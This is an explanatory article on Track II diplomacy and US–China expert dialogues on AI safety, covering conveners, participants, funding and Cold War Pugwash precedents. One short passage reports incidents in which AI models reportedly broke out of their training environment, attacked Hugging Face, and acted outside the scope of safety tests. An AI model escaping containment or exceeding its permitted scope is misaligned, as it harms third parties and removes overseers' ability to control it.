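# Track II diplomacy and scientist-to-scientist dialogues on AI safety

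## What unofficial dialogue between rival states is

Track II diplomacy is unofficial discussion between people from states or communities in conflict. The participants are mostly scientists, scholars and former officials. They know the subject and often know the people who decide on it, but they have no authority to negotiate for their governments or commit them to anything. Americans and Soviets met this way during the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons, and Israelis and Palestinians have met this way for decades. In recent years a number of these meetings, mainly between Chinese and Western participants, have covered AI safety. AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or people losing the ability to direct or stop a system.

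### Tracks one, 1.5 and two

In track one diplomacy, officials talk, and what they say counts as their state's position. The May 2024 meeting in Geneva between American and Chinese delegations, the two governments' first dialogue devoted to AI, was track one even though it produced no agreement.

Participants in Track II dialogue cannot make promises on behalf of their governments. For example, Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, joined several such discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She described them to NPR in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*.

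Track 1.5 lies between the two: serving officials meet with outsiders, but in a private capacity. The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, which the political scientist Susan Shirk founded, has worked like this since 1993, with academics and foreign and defence ministry staff from China, Japan, Russia, the two Koreas and the United States. The terms are used loosely, and Joseph Montville, the American diplomat who helped to coin the vocabulary, classifies Shirk's dialogue as track two in a retrospective essay (Montville, in *Track Two Diplomacy*). Officials attending in a "private capacity" rarely stray far from their ministry's line, and everyone present knows it. But they can listen, and think aloud without their words becoming policy.

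A secret government back channel can look like track two diplomacy from outside, but the people in it speak for their leaders, as Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin did in the Nixon years. A meeting is track two if its participants act without government instructions, whether or not it is secret. Unofficial talks can become official. In Montville's account, the contacts that led to the Oslo Accords of 1993 began as the unofficial initiative of a Norwegian scholar and ended as full track one diplomacy between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. The change came when Israel sent a senior foreign ministry official to the talks.

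An academic conference differs from a closed dialogue in its audience. In December 2026, Chinese scholars and government advisers spoke at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish press report from DonanımHaber, named the speakers and reported their views. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, opposed American executives' calls to slow AI development. A foreign listener cannot tell how much of a public speech like his is meant for the speaker's superiors, and cannot easily press him on it, though he may well hold the same opinion in a closed room.

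People can sign an open letter without ever meeting. Thousands signed the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models, without first having to work anything out with an adversary. Some bodies combine private dialogue with public statements, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which gather Chinese and Western scientists in private and then publish statements under their names.

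### Origin of the term and main types

Scientists of the Pugwash movement were meeting across the Cold War divide from 1957, more than two decades before *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981) gave Track II diplomacy its name. William Davidson was a psychiatrist, and the article dealt mostly with the psychology of violent conflict. It defined Track II as unofficial, unstructured contact, often altruistic and "strategically optimistic, based on best case analysis". This assumed that people can ease a conflict by appealing to a common human capacity for good will.

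By 1987 Montville described track two more soberly, as a process to assist official leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view and without the need to bargain for advantage. It was "in no way a substitute" for official relations. He also wanted it to shape public opinion so that leaders could more safely take risks for peace, and to encourage joint economic development. In 2006 he thought the work on public opinion had been the most neglected part. It is also neglected in the US–China talks on AI that participants have described, which are private meetings of experts and shift elite opinion if they shift any.

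Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, developed the problem-solving workshop, mainly with Israelis and Palestinians from the 1970s onwards. A handful of politically connected people from each side spent a few days together, usually in a university setting, while a panel of social scientists ran the discussion. Before anyone made proposals, Kelman asked each side to explain its needs and fears until the other side understood them. The participants then looked for arrangements that might meet both sides' needs, and finally discussed the political obstacles at home. Kelman wanted the workshops to change the participants and, through them, the politics of each community.

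Harold Saunders, a former assistant secretary of state who had helped Jimmy Carter negotiate the Camp David agreement, developed a method he called sustained dialogue, in which the same group meets many times over months or years. The group moves through five stages: deciding to take part, naming the problems, examining the relationships behind them, working out scenarios for change, and acting together. Saunders ran a dialogue of this kind in Tajikistan from 1993, after years of meetings between Russian and American civilians in the Dartmouth conference series.

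Peter Jones, a Canadian scholar and former official, surveyed the field in his book *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015). The dialogues he describes usually bring together people from opposing sides who have some connection to official circles and want new approaches to a policy question, often with an impartial third party. The book covers dialogues on regional security and arms control as well as attempts to end a war.

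The AI dialogues fit Jones's description better than Kelman's. Chinese and American computer scientists do not bring the grievances of two peoples who have fought over the same land, and much of their subject is technical. Methods for working through historical trauma are therefore of little use to them, but they can adopt Kelman and Saunders's practices of discussing fears before proposals and bringing the same people back.

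### How the talks are supposed to work

Unofficial dialogue starts with candour, because a professor can voice a doubt about national policy without making a concession, as an official would. Sacks told NPR that people speak more openly about sensitive matters in these talks, partly because they feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. This openness is harder to maintain when participants work towards joint recommendations, as another common account of track two describes, because a group that must publish something has begun to negotiate and its members will watch their words.

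Conveners, the people or institutions that invite participants and set the terms, commonly protect candour with the Chatham House Rule. The text published by Chatham House, the London institute the Rule is named after, lets participants use the information they receive but not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or anyone else who attended. RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a guide for events at an American research institute, dates its adoption to 1927. The Rule is less strict than secrecy, and Chatham House sometimes goes "off the record" when it wants something stricter. This is useful for track two because participants can report an argument to a ministry at home without identifying who made it. The Rule also makes the talks hard for outsiders to judge, because nobody may publish who conceded what.

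Candour in turn lets people try out ideas that officials can disown. If the other side reacts badly, officials can say the proposal was only a scholar's idea, and no government loses face. Sarah Beran, the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, gave NPR an example. Direct talks between the American and Chinese militaries had stopped after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. Beran and her colleagues used track two dialogues to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on what topics, and then took the results back into formal channels. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in 2023 to restart the military dialogue. By Beran's account, the ideas came from inside the government, and the unofficial meetings were a place to test them. This is good evidence that officials find track two useful, but weaker evidence that outsiders supply governments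 with ideas they would otherwise lack.

The talks should also correct false beliefs about the other side. A government that expects its rival to race ahead whatever the danger has reason to race too, even if it is mistaken. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, says that dialogues inform policy circles about the other side's views and likely reactions. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who takes part in talks on military AI, says he has lately heard Chinese participants admit that they are behind in some areas but say they still want the dialogue because AI is so important.

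One objection is that participants lose nothing by making such statements. A participant may be sincere but unrepresentative, or may have come to reassure the other side. Repeated meetings help somewhat, since a false picture is harder to keep up over years and in technical detail, but they do not remove the problem.

Personal acquaintance is meant to help in a crisis. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, which discusses newer hotlines, recalls that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts when American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. People who have met for years may at least answer each other's calls. Montville points to the Oslo talks, where many of the negotiators already knew each other from unofficial dialogues, and to press reports of Israelis in tears at the bedside of a Palestinian participant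 who had fallen gravely ill. But he says the difficulty is how to pass such trust on to leaders, and to publics who have met nobody from the other side.

Specialists use the term "transfer" for the movement of ideas from an unofficial dialogue into official policy. It may happen when a participant briefs a minister, when a former official returns to office, or when a paper reaches the right official at the right time. Conveners face a trade-off in choosing participants. People close to power can pass on what they learn but have the most to lose by speaking freely, while independent scholars may have a better conversation but nobody to report it to. Track 1.5 dialogues attempt a compromise. Shanahan credits years of quiet Track II work with making possible the leaders' 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. As a participant, he knows the history,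 but he is also crediting his own circle.

### Why AI safety invites unofficial talks

Chinese and American experts name some of the same dangers, notably cyberattacks and loss of human control, and recent events have made them less hypothetical. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published by the German Marshall Fund, lists incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot later acted outside the intended scope of safety tests. Sacks says she hears a sense of "shared vulnerability" in track two meetings.

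The rivalry immediately complicates official talks on the same dangers. On 8 September 2026 three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms of malicious campaigns of distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's model. Beijing called the charge groundless. American controls on chip exports are a continuing grievance for China. Beran says fear of being held back makes AI one of the hardest subjects for the two countries to discuss, though she thinks none is more important.

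The two sides share some concerns about AI, but their priorities differ. According to NPR, the American side worries about cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control, while the Chinese side worries about regime stability and self-reliance in hardware. This difference lowers expectations in the unofficial meetings as well. Some participants find the Trump administration less engaged with the meetings than previous administrations were. Kennedy thinks track two can gain time and lay groundwork but cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

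Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that a proposed system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents requires only an acknowledgement that both sides are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agrees that the system is easily achievable, but he doubts that the two sides would use it effectively and expects it to do little to reduce competition.

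### Official US–China talks on AI

Track one has not stood still. These are the main official contacts on AI up to the end of November 2026.

- **May 2024, Geneva.** The two governments hold their first dialogue on AI. They issue no joint statement.
- **November 2024.** Biden and Xi agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **May 2026, Beijing.** Donald Trump and Xi discuss an official AI dialogue. Some accounts treat this as the founding agreement, but the governments did not formalise the idea at the time, according to The Straits Times.
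- **20 September 2026, New York.** After meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announces that the dialogue exists and that the US has proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, calls the AI discussion in that round of trade talks the "first". It was the first under the trade consultation mechanism; Geneva came two years earlier.
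- **25–26 September 2026, Washington.** During Xi's state visit the two governments announce a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Their texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprinted, differ in the name. The White House has a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and China's State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".
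- **October 2026.** Preparation. On 2 October a Chinese commentary account, in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, sets out likely topics for November after speaking to people on the Chinese negotiating side and to track two participants. They include a common grading of AI risks and rules on which incidents to report and how fast.
- **10 November 2026.** Bessent says that he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, in a speech that The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covered.
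- **19–20 November 2026, Shenzhen and Washington.** Trump and Xi meet. Xi calls for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump announces "joint guardrails" on AI, without details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted. Bessent adds that both leaders want a human involved in any major military operation. That understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out.
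- **27 November 2026.** The date that both sides had confirmed for the next round of the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese press report. It is unconfirmed whether the delegations met that day.

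## How to set up a dialogue

When the American and Chinese governments first met on AI in Geneva in 2024, private conveners had been bringing experts from the two countries together on the subject for more than four years. Concordia AI (2024), in *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Two of them concentrated on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, put the number of unofficial dialogues on all subjects between China and the United States alone at forty or more. The number of Track II dialogues has since grown, as Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, noted. These are the main series that deal with AI:

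- The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have discussed AI and national security since October 2019. They held their fourteenth round in February 2026, according to CISS (2026).
- The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yaqi Li, in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), lists five meetings since October 2023.
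- The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund run a dialogue on the digital economy that takes in chips, AI and mobile networks. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2026) came out of its eighth round.
- CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, brought Chinese and European experts together four times in 2024 and 2025, as CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) records.
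- A group that includes Jack Shanahan, the retired general, works on military AI and met in Thailand in May 2024. Members described it in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), which does not name the convener.
- The Asia Society takes part in a Track 1.5 dialogue with Chinese government agencies and think tanks. AI was one subject of the third meeting, in Beijing in August 2026, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

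The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is the oldest of these with a known starting date, and several members have described in public how they run it.

### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began

In July 2019 CISS held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum. Afterwards, people from Brookings approached CISS's chair, Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and proposed talks between the two countries on AI and national security. The teams met three months later. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave this account in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a public discussion among members of the dialogue. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation in Australia helps fund the dialogue, traces the idea to a conversation he had with a senior leader about the danger of an arms race.

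Fu led the Chinese team. John Allen, then president of Brookings and a former commander of NATO forces in Afghanistan, led the American one. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes the first three rounds, each a day long. They were held in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020, and by video in October 2020, after the pandemic had stopped travel. By February 2026 the meetings had grown to two days and more than forty people.

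The teams have published an interim report and a glossary of AI terms, and some members from both sides co-wrote Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance in the Military Domain*. They also report several shared understandings, including that humans must make any final decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The aim

The convener first has to decide the goal of the dialogue, because the other decisions depend on it. The goal may be to learn how the other side thinks, agree on vocabulary, publish a common text or give officials a proposal. Learning how the other side thinks requires frank participants but no document. A common text requires participants whose public support carries weight, and they will negotiate its wording. A proposal is wasted unless someone in a ministry is waiting for it.

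Brookings and CISS began with the most modest of these aims. Chris Meserole, who helped to found the dialogue while he was at Brookings, says that talk of an arms race was then common in both capitals and that the two sides had very little contact on AI. He feared that each side would build up its forces based on its worst guess about the other. In the longer term, he hoped that norms for AI might emerge between two powers and then spread, as he believes the rules against nuclear proliferation did. Xiao remembers a similar Chinese aim, which was to have a channel of communication that would prevent misunderstanding. The vocabulary and the search for rules on military AI grew out of that.

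Xiao counts the need to agree on objectives among the project's main lessons. The official Geneva talks of 2024 lacked that agreement. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the think tank's China centre, calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two governments had different expectations of the agenda and the result. In an unofficial dialogue, an example of the same mistake would be one team bringing a draft declaration and the other bringing introductory lectures.

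In *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), a guide for conveners, Guest, Aird and Heide suggest avoiding military uses of AI because people tend to see national security as zero-sum. They recommend discussing AI systems that depart from their makers' intentions, a danger both countries share. But Brookings and CISS were worried about accidental war, which they could hardly discuss without discussing weapons. Their dialogue has lasted, which is some evidence that discussing military uses need not wreck the talks. Its agenda has also moved towards the subject the guide recommends, though. The 2026 round covered loss of control, the grading of AI risks, and misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups.

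### The convener

Brookings and CISS convene their dialogue jointly, and each recruits its own team. This gives both delegations an institution at home that can vouch for them, and neither is the other's guest. Each side also decides whom the other will hear. Li points out that Chinese institutions in this field work closer to the state than Western ones, which gives them influence at home but leaves Western colleagues unsure whether they are hearing a scholar's own analysis.

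A third party such as the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue can invite people whom neither side would have chosen, and can step in when discussion stalls, but it has less influence with ministries in Beijing or Washington. Guest and colleagues want facilitators to point out where participants are talking past each other and to supply technical findings that some of them may not know. They warn above all against a convener who seems to favour one country, because people from the other will stay away. If the convener's standing is too low, well-known invitees will send their assistants instead.

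### The participants

Conveners weigh technical knowledge, access to government and independence when choosing participants, and few people have all three. Concordia AI found that most participants in the dialogues it surveyed were foreign policy and military experts. Academic scientists, company staff and specialists in biosecurity or cybersecurity were less common.

*The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (CISS, 2024) names seventeen members of the Chinese team, most of them scholars of international relations or security. Two are retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University, one directs an institute of military law, and one runs a laboratory on human-computer interaction. Such a team can discuss escalation and the law of war with authority but has less to offer on how to test a language model.

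One sign that participants lack technical knowledge is that the discussion stays at the level of general principles. Members of the Thailand series say that their Chinese counterparts preferred general principles at first, and that only worked examples moved the discussion to specific cases. A lack of access to government shows later, when no officials have heard of the dialogue's results. Official talks also have to balance technical knowledge and access. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite the stalled Geneva meeting and recommend that both governments send senior officials and technical experts together.

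Participants' access can also lead the other side to overestimate their influence. Guest and colleagues advise conveners to make sure participants know the limits of one another's influence. Otherwise, a participant who has argued for caution looks dishonest when his institution does something reckless that he had no power to stop.

Conveners must then decide how many participants to change between meetings. Keeping the same people builds trust, but newcomers widen the circle of contacts and bring new knowledge. Some participants also leave on their own. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence, has replaced Allen as head of the American team, and Meserole left to run the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Xiao's solution is a standing pool of experts, nearly thirty on the Chinese side and more than twenty on the American, so that if one leaves, the others still know what the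 two sides said last time. Not all of them attend every round, but the Chinese pool occasionally meets by itself to keep up with the technology.

A pool of participants can grow too large for one candid conversation. The fifth round, held by video in 2021, had more than 20 members by CISS's count, and the latest had twice as many, so the teams do much of the work in smaller groups on terms and on scenarios.

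### Where and how often to meet

Kahl describes the in-person rounds as meetings in third countries. The first was in Beijing, but the known rounds since then took place in Munich (several times) and in Bali in June 2024, as CISS reported that year. In a neutral place, neither delegation feels it is on the other's ground. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore and Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both countries. Munich is also practical because its annual security conference draws many of the same people in February.

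The digital economy dialogue meets in the two capitals instead. Its seventh round took place in Washington, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), and its eighth in Beijing. Meeting in a capital makes it easy to see officials the next morning. It is almost necessary for a Track 1.5 meeting, because officials can attend without needing approval for a foreign trip. But one delegation always has to travel into the other's jurisdiction.

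Video is cheaper than either, and it worked for Brookings and CISS during the pandemic. Meserole thinks it worked because the teams had already met in person and eaten together. He counts the dinners and side conversations among the main things that built trust. A series that starts on video between strangers probably won't work as well.

The fourteen rounds between October 2019 and February 2026 averaged about one every six months. Hass says progress was uneven, with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before one moved everything forward. A convener who judges a series by its first or second meeting may well end it too early, and funding one meeting at a time encourages that mistake. Long gaps between rounds are also harmful, because AI changes so fast that the previous round's material is out of date. According to CISS (2020), Brookings and CISS filled the gaps with group work, and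 members exchanged their findings before the next session.

### Confidentiality and publication

Most dialogues keep confidential who said what. Deciding whether to disclose who attended is harder. Guest and colleagues note that secrecy makes it easier for some people to attend and speak freely, but makes the dialogue less credible to outsiders. They suggest naming some of the participants. CISS did so in its 2024 list, which ends with a note that a few important members prefer to stay anonymous.

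The teams kept the content of their discussions private. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, Hass and Kahl explain that this discretion was partly meant to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. The teams did write publicly about the dialogue itself, and sooner than Meserole remembers. He says they agreed at the start to keep out of public view and published nothing about it for a few years, but CISS's *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (2020) appeared the day after that meeting, and Fu and Allen wrote their article ten months later.

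Conveners who do publish can choose between a joint text and parallel ones. The digital economy dialogue is off the record, but its members publish joint recommendations with a list of delegates, so readers can see that named people from both countries endorsed the same text. Guest and colleagues think a published statement of shared concern can correct the belief that the other side does not care about safety. However, the two sides have to negotiate the wording of a joint text. For their glossary, Brookings and CISS instead compared the definitions that each country's official bodies had already published. Neither side had to compromise, and readers can see exactly where the two differ.

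Publishing too early leads participants to recite positions they could have stated without attending, but if the convener never publishes, funders, officials and critics have only the participants' word that anything happened.

### What to do in the room

Before the first Brookings–Tsinghua rounds, each team sent the other memos explaining its understanding of a topic. Meserole thinks the most useful memos described how AI systems fail. He argues that a state is tempted to cut corners too if it thinks its rival does not understand these failures. Once both teams had described the failures in writing, neither could still claim that the other did not understand the technology. Meserole believes this helped answer people at home who wanted to rush military AI into service. The memos are not public, so outsiders cannot check their content or whether they had this effect.

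The teams then worked through scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution in California, began with simple hypothetical cases. She included AI and nuclear weapons in the first batch, unsure whether the group was ready for the topic, and found that it was. She wrote each case so that the accident could have happened to either country. Later, when the teams met in person, she mixed Americans and Chinese on the same side of a game and had them try to keep an AI error from escalating into a war. The teams also took turns writing the cases. Each team learned what the other feared most from the cases it wrote, and Schneider found the differences between their choices informative.

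The Thailand group used a case in which an algorithm kills a pilot from the other country. The players soon saw that nobody would believe the attacker's claim of an accident unless it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and on opening its systems to inspection. The group went on to draft standards for testing military AI and for investigating accidents. Not every exchange went well. An American participant remembers a Chinese official, who may have been joking, proposing a 75 per cent safety level and asking whether the cost was "One dead American?"

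### Money

The Berggruen Institute, a private think tank based in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, with no money from either government. Li thinks private funding is one reason the dialogue has survived. US–China climate cooperation depended on presidential sponsorship and shrank when Donald Trump withdrew it in his first term, whereas foundations do not change course with an election.

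Few foundations fund this work, and those that do can change their minds. Li names Berggruen, Minderoo and Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, as principal donors to unofficial research cooperation on AI. CISS credited only Minderoo for the Bali round, and Kahl said in 2025 that the dialogue would not be possible without its support. Conveners who rely on one foundation instead of a government are still dependent, because the foundation could end the dialogue by not renewing its grant.

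Donors also have views. Forrest wants military AI to spare civilians, under the slogan "no harm to citizens". When he introduced the dialogue in public he spoke mostly about that goal, while Kahl stressed that Brookings remains independent. A sign of donor influence would be an agenda that follows the donor's interests more closely than the participants'. Guest and colleagues advise conveners to look for non-partisan money, and an Australian foundation is closer to neutral than either government, though Australia is an American ally.

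### Talking to officials before and after

R. David Edelman, an American participant who has served in government, says that officials have no time for a hundred hours of dialogue or fifty-page studies, and rely on outsiders to explore possible directions. A dialogue is useful only if its participants know what officials need and report back what they heard.

The American members of the Thailand group met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices before they flew out, and had planned another meeting for their return. One of the Americans says a former official can simply debrief old colleagues over a beer and hope the Chinese participants do the same. A team that doesn't talk to its government beforehand may spend two days on a question the government has already settled. But if the team takes detailed instructions, it becomes a back channel, and the other side will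 soon stop treating its remarks as personal views.

### Obstacles

Some participants will need a visa for almost any venue. Chinese participants need one for Munich or Geneva, but since February 2024 both Chinese and American citizens have been able to make short visits to Singapore without one. Chinese academics and retired officers generally need permission from their institutions to travel abroad, and Americans with security clearances must report foreign trips. A convener therefore has to send invitations months ahead and keep replacements ready.

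Technical discussions also raise legal questions. Under American export rules, sharing controlled technical information with a foreigner in conversation counts as an export, even in the United States. The rules don't cover published information or the results of fundamental research intended for publication. Scientists can therefore discuss published papers freely, but an engineer who wants to explain an unpublished method should ask a lawyer first. In 2023 China extended its counter-espionage law to documents and data related to national security, and the wording is broad enough that a careful scholar would keep to published material too.

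Participants can do harm even when what they say is legal. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the US-based Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes two ways this can happen. Participants may spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or they may reveal how advanced their country's capabilities are when its government would rather keep that private. Guest and colleagues suggest a rule against sharing technical specifics and a preference for conceptual questions. This makes the talks safer, but it also leaves out details that engineers would need to act on them.

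Participants may also face suspicion at home. Colleagues may see them as consorting with an adversary, and officials may think private citizens are trying to run foreign policy. In the United States, the Logan Act of 1799 forbids unauthorised citizens to negotiate with foreign governments over disputes. No court has ever convicted anyone under it, but critics can still cite it. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people from other countries too, so that the meeting looks less like a private deal between Americans and Chinese. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has kept to two teams and relied on the seniority of their leaders for protection.

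Spying is hard to rule out. A former senior American official in the Thailand group assumes that someone at every meeting is assigned to collect information on the Americans. He does not mind, because a report through intelligence channels may reach Chinese decision-makers faster than anything he could send himself.

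## How Soviet and American scientists discussed arms control

The Soviet and American scientists who met during the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons also had to deal with spies, suspicious governments and a shortage of money. Historians can study those meetings more closely than anyone can yet study the AI dialogues, because some of the Soviet files are open, including the Communist Party's orders to its delegates and the reports the delegates wrote when they got home. The best-documented series is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran it for many years.

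### The Manifesto and the first conference

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London, which he had signed with Albert Einstein and nine others. It warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race, asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully, and called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Nine of the eleven signatories had Nobel Prizes, and one, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Eastern bloc. Another signatory, Joseph Rotblat, had worked on the atomic bomb during the war. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) recalls that he and his colleagues did so because they feared a German bomb, and that the fear proved unfounded.

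No Soviet scientist signed the 1955 Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Russell had sent a draft to the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who replied, with the Party leadership's approval, that he was cautiously interested but wanted to meet and edit the text first. Fabian Lüscher describes this exchange from Soviet archives in his chapter of *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, edited by Kraft and Sachse (2020). In October 1956 Russell met Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, in a Welsh village and promised that participants in the planned conference would meet as scientists and leave political demands off the agenda.

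The organisers planned to meet in India but were prevented by the Suez crisis. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, then offered to pay if they came to his lodge in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, where twenty-two scientists met in July 1957. Topchiev reported to the Academy that the Soviet and American delegates had disagreed fiercely about politics, but that scientists with different convictions could find a common language when the vital interests of mankind were at stake. He needed to make both points to show his superiors that he had conceded nothing and to give them a reason to send him again.

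### Who chose the delegates

A small body called the Continuing Committee ran Pugwash and decided whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation. Its first five members were Russell, Rotblat, Skobeltsyn, the British physicist Cecil Powell and the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch. The British and American members looked for Western scientists from the left and the right, including some with government connections, so that critics could not dismiss the conferences as a communist front. Under Rotblat's principle, participants represented only themselves.

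The Soviet participants never acted independently of their government. The Party's Central Committee approved the delegation for the first conference, which consisted of three scientists and Vladimir Pavlichenko. Pavlichenko was officially Topchiev's translator and aide, but he also monitored the meeting for the KGB. Before the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in 1958, the delegates received twelve pages of directives. They were to press for a ban on nuclear weapons and tests, and to cite Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union had launched the previous autumn, as proof that the matter was urgent. They could discuss the health effects of fallout from bombs but had to insist that civilian nuclear power was harmless. Afterwards they reported on how well they had followed the directives.

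This control helped the dialogue in one way, because the Soviet delegates belonged to the country's scientific and political elite and could take ideas to its leaders. At Lac Beauport the American physicist Leo Szilard proposed that ten to fifteen Soviet and American scientists should discuss disarmament separately. By June, Topchiev had put the idea to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, with the support of the head of the Soviet atomic programme, and the Party leadership had agreed. Western participants spoke more freely, but many were outsiders whom their own governments distrusted.

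American scientists came under pressure too. In 1961 Senator Thomas Dodd published a report that called the conferences "communist conclaves". President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, refused to send the customary presidential greeting to the 1964 conference. Bernard Feld, a physicist who led the American group, later admitted in a letter that he had taken a more establishment line than usual at the 1965 meeting in Venice because many people in Washington saw it as a test. NATO countries' travel restrictions also kept East German scientists away from the 1962 conference in London. These pressures were milder than written orders from a ruling party, but they also affected what scientists said and who could attend.

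The Chinese government decided whether its scientists took part in Pugwash. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first conference and three more by 1960. The government then kept its scientists away until 1985. In the meantime, Zhou kept in touch with foreign colleagues and passed on some of their initiatives.

### How the conferences worked

Conferences lasted three to five days. Participants circulated papers in advance, discussed them in plenary sessions and, from 1961, split into working groups. The Chatham House Rule applied. The organisers set aside small rooms for private conversations and filled the evenings with dinners and concerts. They also claimed that scientists shared a common language and could put national loyalties aside for a few days. Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths, but think they helped bring people to the conferences and keep them coming back during crises.

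The public record of a meeting could mislead. After the sixth conference, in Moscow in 1960, the official statement described a cordial and constructive atmosphere. The Soviet delegation's internal report described arguments with the Americans from the beginning and named the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty as one of those who had provoked them. Neither account is neutral, since the public statement was meant to protect the conferences and the Soviet delegates had to show that they had stood up to the Americans.

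Money was short throughout. Eaton wanted to speak at the conferences and liked publicity, and in 1960 he accepted the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize, which gave American anti-communists another reason to attack the scientists. The scientists eventually dropped him and struggled to replace his money. In 1963 the American group estimated that it needed $50,000 a year, but it usually managed on about half of that (Karnofsky 2019, *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*). Grants from the Ford Foundation later eased the problem.

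### Dartmouth, the Doty group and CISAC

Pugwash had no monopoly on unofficial contact. Three other channels mattered for arms control.

The Dartmouth Conferences began in October 1960 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Norman Cousins, editor of the magazine *Saturday Review*, organised them with President Eisenhower's encouragement. He brought together writers, scholars, businessmen and former officials, so the discussions covered US-Soviet relations more broadly than those at Pugwash. The third conference met in Massachusetts during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the participants decided to continue. Dartmouth later set up task forces that met between the main conferences, including one on regional conflicts in which Harold Saunders took part.

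Szilard's small group first met in Moscow after the 1960 Pugwash conference. He was ill, and Doty took over his correspondence with Topchiev. The Soviet–American Disarmament Study Group grew out of this and met from 1964 until the mid-1970s, sponsored by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The same people could return to an argument year after year. Some of them moved into government, most prominently Henry Kissinger, who became Richard Nixon's national security adviser in 1969.

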